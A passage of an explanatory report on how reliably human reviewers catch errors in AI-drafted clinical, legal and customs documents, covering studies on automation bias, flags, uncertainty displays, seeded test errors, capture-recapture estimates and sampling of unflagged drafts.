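Clinicians may not have noticed the errors. A simple question about a repeat prescription is easier for the software to answer correctly, and the draft takes a clinician little effort to use. That alone could make the error rate lower in the drafts clinicians used.

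The checker was not very reliable either. A physician who reviewed 100 of the messages found errors in 57 drafts, while the checker found errors in 36. At the most detailed level, the checker found 58% of the errors that the physician found, and only 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. If the checker missed the same subtle errors that clinicians miss, the drafts they used would seem to have fewer errors than they did.

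Clinicians mostly avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Drafts that failed to recognise a need for urgent care, as two of Biro's did, were 1.1 percentage points more common among those they used. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but 1.1 points of 132 drafts is only one or two drafts, so the result fits the simulation but adds little evidence.

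All 36 errors were in the unedited drafts. The study didn't check how many remained in the replies patients received, so it measures reviewers' choices rather than how many errors they caught.

### Would reviewers do better with real patients?

The catch rate in Biro's study might be low because the study was a simulation. Missing the blood clot could not harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, so physicians may have read the replies less carefully than they would real ones.

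However, simulations can also make people more careful. The participants knew that researchers would examine their replies, and they didn't have a full waiting room. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. Real stakes would have to prevent 85% of the misses to raise the catch rate from a third to a reliable 90%.

The studies of live use can't settle this, because none of them counted the errors that physicians missed.

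The reviewers in these tests had also never met the patient, which is a serious objection to applying the results to AI scribe notes. The treating clinician normally signs those notes and, having just seen the patient, knows whether an examination happened, which drug they discussed and what the patient was worried about.

This explanation is less convincing for Biro's four errors. Having met the patient wouldn't help a physician recognise a typo in a drug name or out-of-date vaccination advice, and the signs of a clot or ketoacidosis were presumably in the patient's message. Fox and colleagues describe these physicians as working without the source document, but according to PcMED Project, they could see each message and its draft. They may have lacked the full medical record, and seeing it could have prompted some of them to think of diabetes.

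The NYU result is more open to this objection. A reviewer who has ten minutes with a record is less equipped to catch errors than a resident who has looked after the patient for five days, especially when the error is two events in the wrong order, which the resident might have noticed immediately.

In the Stanford discharges, many of the omissions that treating physicians reported concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. The physician responsible for the patient that morning could know about both, but a reviewer with only the notes that the software had used would not have noticed that anything was missing.

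Treating physicians also miss errors. Those in the UC Davis survey had seen the patients themselves and usually answered the same day, but nobody independently counted what they overlooked. Remembering the visit could also cause a physician to miss errors, by reading what happened into a note that doesn't mention it.

Many people who review AI drafts know only what is in the documents. An administrator who checks a scribe's note against its transcript wasn't in the consultation, and a customs broker seldom sees the goods. A test that gives reviewers only the documents is a reasonable model of these jobs, but it underestimates how many errors a treating physician would catch.

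### The missing figure for flagged text

None of the catch rates above measures how well people check passages that software has marked as doubtful. Of the studies here, only CARE's included reviews with such flags. The source links at Stanford and NYU show where a fact came from but don't mark which facts to doubt.

A hospital that applied Biro's figure to flagged-only review would be assuming that flags don't change the share of errors reviewers catch. If the system flags 85% of errors and reviewers catch a third of those, 28% of all errors get corrected, compared with a third under full review.

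Flagged-only review can catch as many errors as full review if flags raise reviewers' catch rate enough. If 85% of errors are flagged and full review catches a third of all errors, reviewers need to catch 39% of the flagged ones to match it (0.333/0.85). If full review catches 69%, the rate at which one of the doctors in *MEDEC* caught wrong diagnoses, they need to catch 81%.

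## What raises or lowers the catch rate

Flags raise the catch rate only if they counter the reasons reviewers miss errors. Experiments suggest four: reviewers trust the machine's answer, errors are rare, fluent wording gives no sign of a mistake, and the source takes too long to open. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of checking, mainly in radiology and pharmacy.

### Why reviewers miss errors

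People accept more wrong answers when an AI justifies them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 members of the public answers that an AI system had extracted from three science articles. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong, matching them to the correct ones in format and detail. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a second AI. This second AI was told to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong.

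The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. When 30% of answers are wrong, the catch rate is 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. For the group with the whole article, that is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or 74%.

| What people could open | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% |
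| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% |

Reading explanations instead of the article cut both the time per answer and the catch rate by almost half. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 85.7% to 80.8%, because people who read explanations rarely rejected a correct answer. They couldn't open the article, so a reviewer who has both might do better.

AI assistance can also help reviewers least when the AI is wrong, which is when they need help most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be chance. The researchers call this overreliance, although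 people did no worse with the assistance than without it.

People also monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, and so miss the few failures. Biro and Salvador call this vigilance decrement in their brief for AHRQ. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists miss more cancers as cancer becomes rarer. Using software to remove half of the cases would not help much, because it would only raise the share of women with cancer from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

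Flags can change the proportion of errors much more. In the earlier batch of 1,000 summaries, 39% of the flagged summaries were wrong, compared with 1.9% of the others and 10% overall. If the rare-target effect also applies to text, flags should make reviewers more alert to flagged passages and less alert to everything else.

No experiment appears to have varied the share of faulty AI drafts and measured the catch rate at each level. The closest experiment with generative AI, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured how much people used the AI, not how many errors they caught. In it, 577 people drew diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Failures on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, so an absurd mistake, such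 as a patient named "Gemzar", may not make a reviewer much more careful than a subtle one would.

*Traceable Text* (2024) shows how fluent wording and slow access to the source affect how many errors readers catch. About 20 people answered questions about medical notes and their AI summaries, some of which contained real GPT-4 hallucinations. On those summaries, they got 12.5% of the answers right without links and 70% right when each phrase in the summary linked to the matching passage in the note. The links also cut the average time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. People were about as confident without links as with them, even though they were wrong far more often.

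The researchers wrote tricky questions and counted an answer only if every option was right, so the 12.5% is not a catch rate. The links made less difference on summaries that experts had verified, where 90% of answers were correct with links and 75% without. That gap may be due to chance. Links also do little to help reviewers find omissions, though two participants noticed passages in the note that the summary had left out.

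### How prompts change what radiologists see

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD), which is similar to flagging, for more than 20 years. CAD marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and researchers can test it on cases where they know who had cancer.

Computer prompts can help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms originally read as negative, including 31 from women who later developed cancer. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without prompts and 42.1% with them. With prompts, they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women for further tests, up from 16.9%. On average, each radiologist found about three more cancers and raised about six more false alarms across the whole set.

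Part of the benefit may come from where people look. An eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). This shift is harmless as long as the software has flagged the right places. According to *Sharper Screening*, AI support improved radiologists' overall accuracy, although sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) were about the same with and without it. Reading times were also similar, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without.

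In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested how readers perform when the software misses cancers. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cancers so that the software had missed 20. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's prompts, and 19 others later saw them without.

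| What the software had done | Cancers recalled without prompts | Cancers recalled with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other spots | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The readers with prompts did much worse on cancers that the software had left unmarked. But the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and the group with prompts also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, and correct prompts shouldn't cause it. If it means that this group recalled fewer patients overall, the effect on unmarked cancers would be closer to 16 points than 25. Excluding cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the figures for unmarked cancers were 54% without prompts and 33% with them.

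Readers may have ended their search early when they saw no prompt. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some took a missing prompt as a sign that a doubtful spot they had noticed was harmless. This inference can be reasonable, because the software marked so many healthy films that an unmarked one was more likely to be healthy. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, where it had missed far fewer cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

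In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided unequal groups by testing the same ten NHS readers twice, six weeks apart, with newer AI software the second time. On 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on those images slightly less often.

Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. It should have led readers to recall more of the healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, but the share they correctly left alone rose from 21% to 39%. Perhaps they had become less willing to recall anyone by the second session, which would also lower the number of cancers they found. Or the software's scores may have reassured them. It displayed a prompt for any score from 10 to 100, and in one healthy case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance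 on mammography*, all three prompts scored 35 or less. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in that case without AI, but only two did with it. Prompts also slowed readers, with the median reading taking 25 seconds when none were on screen and 34 seconds when there were four or more.

Both tests included far more software misses than a radiologist would see at work. The effect can disappear when misses are only as common as they are in practice. In the trial that preceded Alberdi's study, 50 readers did about equally well with and without prompts across 180 cases. A 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients found no benefit from computer-aided detection, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*. The average effect would be near zero if readers found more of the marked cancers and fewer of the unmarked ones, but also if they ignored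 the prompts.

### Labels and highlights on machine-written text

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. This is a reasonable concern, but the developers did not test it.

The closest test with clinical text involved machine translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients the Chinese version of 28 sentences from discharge instructions. They first decided without help. Then 30 saw a quality label for each sentence, and 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English.

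The labels worked better overall. The researchers used a score that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones, and labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could be chance. But back-translation worked better for dangerous errors. When a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics was seriously mistranslated, 94% of physicians with the back-translation withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with the label. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

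Much of this is due to the labels. Bilingual physicians had rated nine of the translations as posing at least a moderate clinical risk. The software gave two of these its best label, five its middle label, for translations that kept most of the meaning, and two its lowest. A physician who can't read Chinese can't tell when the missing part is the dose. The study compared labels with back-translation on these errors, so it doesn't establish that labels made physicians less careful than they would have been without help.

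In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, highlighting had no significant effect on how often people made the wrong decision when the AI's suggestion was wrong. People made more of these errors when the AI gave written reasoning. With highlights alone, experienced tutors erred in 65% of these cases and people recruited online in 79%.

### What CARE's clinicians did with the flags

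To test CARE's flags for hallucinations and omissions, Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, each review 25 documents covering consultations and hospital stays. The team randomly assigned each document to a review with flags (37 reviews) or without them (38).

The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary omitted, and then edited the summary. GPT-5's labels determined which omissions counted as real. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the results do not apply to the thresholds in the published paper.

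| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |

Average review time was almost the same, 11.4 minutes without flags and 11.3 with them. All three clinicians found a larger share of the omissions with flags, but the overall gain of 9.9 points might be chance (p = 0.08). Results varied widely between clinicians, whose rates rose from 70% to 71%, from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%.

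The 79.0% counts every true omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it, so it is not a human catch rate. A system that flagged the entire source would score 100% even if the clinician read none of the flags.

In the published figures, CARE flagged 56.7% of the true omissions. The clinicians highlighted 60.3%, including 22.3% that CARE had not flagged, so the remaining 38.0 points must have been omissions that CARE had flagged. They therefore highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions (38.0/56.7) and 51% of the unflagged ones (22.3/43.3). The 51% is almost the same as the 50.4% they found without any flags, so there is no sign here that flags made them check the rest less carefully.

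These are rough estimates from averages over a few dozen reviews. The 67% may be too low, because a clinician might not bother to highlight a sentence the software had already coloured. Part of the gap between 67% and 51% may also come from CARE flagging the more obvious omissions.

Most of CARE's flags were false alarms by GPT-5's labels. It flagged about 25 source sentences per review, and only 17.7% were true omissions. The figure for the clinicians' own highlights was similarly low, at 15.2%, which suggests that their judgment of what belongs in a summary differed from GPT-5's labels.

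Flags made no difference to the edited summaries, which are closer to what a patient's next doctor would read. A GPT-5 recheck of 70 edited summaries showed that editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. With flags, clinicians seem to have noticed more omissions without repairing more of them.

Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences in reviews with flags and 47% in reviews without. The flags probably don't explain the difference, because in the reviews that had them, clinicians changed 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would make any flags in them irrelevant.

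### A trial with pharmacists

Software can also display a measure of uncertainty for each answer. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of pills in a vial with a reference image, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. Half saw only the AI's answer on whether the pills matched. The others also saw a chart of how its predictions varied.

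In each block with AI help, 24 of the 100 vials held the wrong drug. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Vial and AI advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting (22 vials) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
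| Right drug, AI advises rejecting (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists caught 81% of the wrong drugs without AI, 91% with AI advice alone and 95% when a chart also showed the AI's uncertainty (weighted by the number of vials). They were also faster with the chart than without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected a vial. AI advice without the chart saved no time.

Pharmacists with the chart also raised more false alarms, rejecting 7.6% of correctly filled vials, compared with 4.6% for those with plain advice and 5.4% for those without AI. The extra false alarms seem acceptable, because a needless second look at a vial does less harm than handing over the wrong drug.

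The researchers also conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is very weak. The 15 pharmacists in each group saw two such vials each, so the rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

### Forced checks, second readers and AI checkers

Software could require reviewers to confirm each allergy and dose separately before they sign. No published trial appears to have tested this with AI-drafted clinical or customs documents, and tests of similar ideas have had mixed results. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques meant to make people stop and reconsider, did not reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such techniques in AI-assisted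 writing and found significant differences in overreliance between only some of them.

Another suggestion is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists first read the image without AI and write down their impression. Asking them to look first may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films as usual before turning to the prompts, but they still recalled few of the unmarked cancers. Writing the impression down would at least leave a record of the reviewer's initial view.

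A second reader is a simpler remedy, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that its value depends on whether the two readers miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But real errors differ in difficulty. If each reader catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%.

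Double reading in radiology fits the less optimistic calculation. Alberdi and colleagues report that readers usually find around 80% of cancers. An independent second reader would raise that to 96%, a relative gain of 20%, but *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the actual gain at 5% to 15%.

A second review can still be worth paying for. For the 220 flagged summaries in the earlier batch, it would cost $880 at $4 each. If it raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, reviewers would correct about 13 more errors, saving about $5,100 at $400 per error. The second reviewer should not see the first one's corrections or signature, since these could cause the same misplaced trust as an AI answer.

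An AI checker can replace the second reader at much lower cost. The best omission checker that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones. With this checker, a reviewer who finds half of all omissions alone and acts on every correct flag would catch 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.369, or 68%, if the omissions the checker finds are unrelated to those the reviewer finds.

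This estimate is optimistic, because CARE's clinicians highlighted only two thirds of the omissions that the software showed them. A flag may also direct the reviewer to the wrong fact. When the team's slower pipeline flagged real notes with an omission that the researchers had verified, a flag named that omission in three quarters of the notes. In the rest, the reviewer would need to find it unaided.

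### The dispute over vigilance

Some researchers conclude that human attention can't be the main protection against AI errors. Biro and Salvador point out that hospitals buy these tools to save clinicians effort, and clinicians may save it by reviewing less carefully. On this view, asking them to concentrate harder cancels out the effort the tools were bought to save. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that most official guidance asks for a human check without explaining which step needs one or how an organisation could test its effect.

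*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, argues that reviewers can find a relevant case missing from a draft only by redoing the research, however carefully they read the draft. The same applies to an allergy missing from a clinical note.

Better tools can change what reviewers have to do. Filippo Pesapane, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, expects progress from "better interfaces, better workflows, and better cognitive discipline" as well as better models. If a summary links to its evidence, a reviewer can check a fluent sentence with one click, even without suspecting an error. With a list of facts from the transcript, the reviewer no longer has to imagine what might be missing. Someone still has to redo part of the work, as argued in the legal paper, but software can do much of it.

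Irons and colleagues offer a rule for choosing such tools, based on earlier research on automation. That research found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at catching its errors when it also recommends a decision. Their own results fit this pattern, since people caught 81% of errors using retrieved paragraphs and 41% using explanations. The results for dangerous translations also fit, as physicians did better with the back-translation than with a verdict on quality. The pharmacists are an exception because they caught more wrong drugs when the software advised them what to do.

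The reply is well supported for false statements, as long as the source is available. The support is weaker for omissions, where CARE's flags did not improve the edited summaries. It also depends on tests in which errors were common. About 30% of the answers in Irons's study, 24% of the vials in the pharmacy trial and 13 of the 28 translations were wrong. Among the unflagged summaries in the earlier batch, one in 52 was wrong.

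Ordinary work could be quite different from the pharmacy trial. Lester and colleagues put real dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions, which means a pharmacist would see about one wrong drug in every 67 vials. Their software is normally right 98.5% of the time, but they lowered this to 79% for the experiment. If it wrongly rejected 1.5% of correctly filled vials in ordinary use, about half of its warnings would be false. Nobody has tested whether pharmacists would still catch 95% of wrong drugs after a month of working under these conditions.

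## Measuring the catch rate in daily operation

A pharmacy has to measure how many wrong drugs its own staff catch on an ordinary day, because the trial figures come from other people working under other conditions. Reviewers differ widely even on the same kind of work. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites a study in which reviewers of legal documents found between 25% and 80% of the relevant ones, with an average of 59%. At the costs used earlier, the chance of error at which review breaks even would range from 1.3% to 4%, so an organisation that borrows the average could set its threshold badly wrong.

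Whoever measures the catch rate has to decide what counts as an error before starting, since a strict and a lenient standard can give very different catch rates for the same work.

### Why edit counts are a poor substitute

A reviewer can improve the style of a sentence and leave the error in it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it fixed an error. According to Taylor, the scribe vendor at UC Davis divided the number of words that physicians added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the final note. Correcting a halved paracetamol dose changes only one or two words, at most 0.5% of a 400-word note, while a change of style might affect far more.

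Taylor suggests watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that they are reviewing less carefully. Such changes can warn of a problem, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained.

### Seeded errors

With seeded errors, the organisation knows the number because it put them there. The number of seeds it needs is

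n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 points, n is 92.2, so 93 seeds are enough. A margin of 5 points takes 369. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, the organisation would need about 385 seeds before the fall and as many after it. A set of 93 can therefore distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of a third, but it will often miss a gradual decline.

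The formula assumes 93 separate results. Showing the same four errors to 23 reviewers gives 92 results, but they describe only four errors.

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

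In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more test images also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But screeners did better on the test images than on the real items, of which they found 79%, so the test results overstated their catch rate.

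One reason may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of these images had visual faults or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

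A clinic or broker can reduce both problems by planting copies of errors that its own system has made and retiring each one after a few uses. The planted errors should include omissions, although these take more work to create.

A missed test image does no harm, because the bag never held a gun. A missed seeded dose could reach a patient's record, so the software has to keep the seeded text separate:

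1. It stores the real draft and shows the reviewer a copy with one seeded error.
2. When the reviewer tries to sign, it logs whether the error is still there, blocks the release and deletes the copy.
3. It tells the reviewer about the seed at once and shows the real draft, with the reviewer's other corrections carried over, for checking and signing.

No other system should be able to read the seeded copy, including any AI that drafts later notes. The extra step takes time, so seeding is a poor fit for documents due within minutes. Reviewers should know that the organisation uses seeds, as the screeners knew about the test images, but they should not know which drafts contain them.

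If the organisation seeded errors in 2% of the 220 summaries flagged each day, it would have its 93 results in about 21 working days. Seeding errors at the same rate in unflagged summaries, of which 1.9% are already wrong, would roughly double the number of errors, and reviewers might become more alert. Airports want this effect, but it would mean that the measured catch rate applied only while the seeding continued.

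Ninety-three seeds shared among a team are also too few to measure any one reviewer reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly. A measure reliable enough for decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, took 159 to 324 tests.

A safer version keeps the test cases out of the live system. *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch programme of this kind. Every three months, hospital pharmacies receive an email with two fictitious patients whose medication lists contain prescribing errors. They have a month to report the errors they find, and they get feedback after two months. In an earlier study of 57 pharmacies, *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (2013), staff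 detected 59% of the errors.

Everyone in the programme knows which patients are fictitious, so staff may well catch fewer errors on a busy afternoon than in the programme. It is also slow: at about 4.5 errors per patient, as in the earlier study, a single pharmacy would need more than two and a half years to reach 93 errors.

### Two independent reviewers

Planted errors measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. To estimate the rate for real errors, two reviewers can check the same drafts separately and compare which errors each found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

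Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. A found 18 of B's 24 errors, or 75%. If A finds 75% of all errors, and that came to 30, there must be 40 in total:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 errors (30 + 24 − 18), and both missed an estimated four. Reviewer A caught an estimated 75% of all errors, and reviewer B caught an estimated 60%.

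El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated six estimators for software inspections and preferred Chapman's estimator, which corrects for small samples. Here it gives an estimate of 31 × 25 / 19 − 1, or 39.8, total errors, with a 95% range from 36 to about 45.

The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total number of errors when some are hard for both reviewers. Suppose there are 100 errors, and the earlier pair of reviewers each catch 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. Each reviewer finds 60 errors, and both find about 45 of the same ones (40.5 easy and 4.5 hard). The formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 errors instead of 100, and a catch rate of 75% per reviewer instead of 60%. Together the reviewers have found 75 errors, so the estimated number remaining is five, when the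 actual number is 25.

Errors that no reviewer finds don't affect the estimate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI systems on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The other seven were all omissions. Human reviewers may miss different errors than AI systems do, but an omitted allergy that neither reviewer thinks to look for would also be left out of the estimate.

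*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested the models on real inspections and found that they substantially underestimated the number of defects when there were fewer than four inspectors. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate of 40 as a probable minimum, and the catch rates of 75% and 60% as the highest the two reviewers are likely to have achieved.

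If the reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on drugs and the other on follow-up, they will share few findings and the estimated total will be too high. False alarms can also inflate it. If the six errors that only B reported turned out to be correct statements, the estimate would fall from 40 to 30. A third person should therefore check every finding against the source before the total is calculated.

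### Samples of unflagged documents

When reviewers read only flagged documents, the review log can't show how many errors the system failed to flag. To estimate that number, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged documents.

Suppose that over ten days like the earlier batch, the system flags 2,200 of 10,000 summaries and leaves 7,800 unflagged. A checker reads 520 of the unflagged summaries and finds 10 wrong, or 1.9%, which implies about 150 wrong among the 7,800. If 850 of the flagged summaries are wrong, flag recall is 850/(850 + 150), or 85%. Because the sample is small, the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 92%.

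The 850 has to count all the flagged summaries that are wrong, including those reviewers miss. Reviewers who catch 60% would correct only 510, and using that number would give a flag recall of 77%. To recover the 850, the organisation can divide the 510 by the catch rate from its seeded errors, or have a second person recheck some of the flagged summaries. The sample of unflagged summaries also needs careful checking. If the checker caught only 60% of errors, they would find 6 wrong summaries instead of 10, and flag recall would appear to be 90%.

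The 1.9% means little without the other figures. If 1.9% of all drafts were wrong and the system flagged none of the wrong ones, a sample would still show 1.9%. Grossman and Cormack make this point about legal searches, where vendors often present a low share of missed documents as proof that the search worked.

The recommended sample tests the software and the reviewers together. An expert reads 400 documents that reviewers selected, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software never sent to them. The documents are in mixed order, and the expert isn't told which group each came from, because knowing would affect the judgement. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, then with 95% confidence at most 0.23% of the documents the software excluded are relevant. A hospital could draw its sample from passages that reviewers changed, flagged passages they left unchanged and passages nobody checked.

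Medical laboratories face the same problem with cervical smears that a first reader has called negative. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that laboratories re-examine at least 10% of these smears, some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. Including higher-risk cases finds more errors, but an organisation that does so must weight the two groups when it calculates flag recall, or it will overestimate the errors in the cases it did not re-examine.

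A sample also gives no information about documents that had no chance of selection. US customs estimates lost revenue from a statistical sample of entry summaries. Goods travelling "in bond" cross the country before anyone pays duty, and they have no entry summary until they enter US commerce. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Improve its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2026) points out that if these goods go missing on the way, the loss never appears in the estimate. A freight company that samples only filed entries would similarly miss any shipment its software had lost or assigned to the wrong customer.

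### When to calibrate again

In the same audit, the auditors found that Customs relied on two reports to list overdue in-bond shipments, but the rule for flagging them used an irrelevant date. The agency didn't test the reports' accuracy before changing the rule in December 2022. For the 2020 fiscal year, the old rule listed 1.23 million overdue records and the new one 736,848. One of the reports went from 516,080 records to none, and the auditors still doubted its accuracy. They recommended checking a sample every year for at least three years once the rule is corrected.

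| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or note template | Label new documents, reset the threshold and sample the unflagged documents |
| Document type, supplier or clinic | Do the same for the new group separately, because an overall average can hide it |
| Reviewers, their training or the review screen | Measure the catch rate with new seeds, then recalculate which items are worth reviewing |

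A vendor may change its model without telling anyone. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number from any of the three AI scribes they tested, so they could only record each note's date. A clinic without version numbers could run the same recorded consultations through its scribe every week and count the errors. It could also track the share of drafts that the system flags. If the system normally flags 220 of 1,000 drafts a day, the count will rarely fall below 180 or rise above 260 by chance, so a day outside that range is worth investigating.

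### What to record for each review

These measurements depend on details that a signature doesn't capture. For each review, the software should log:

- the document type, the draft as the reviewer saw it and the final text
- the model version, or the date if the vendor gives no version
- the confidence scores, the threshold and the flags
- the reviewer, the waiting time and the reviewing time
- which source passages the reviewer opened
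- the outcome of each flag, and the evidence for it
- whether the draft was part of a seeded test, a double review or a random sample

How often reviewers open the source is probably more informative than how often they edit the summary. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts and could look up a limited number of lines in companies' financial statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. The experiment tested only one model on 25 faulty drafts per setting, and people can sometimes spot an error from memory. But if a reviewer who wasn't in the consultation approves a dose without opening the transcript, nobody has checked that dose against its source.

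Checkers need the source too, so a clinic has to draw and check its sample before the AI scribe deletes the transcripts.
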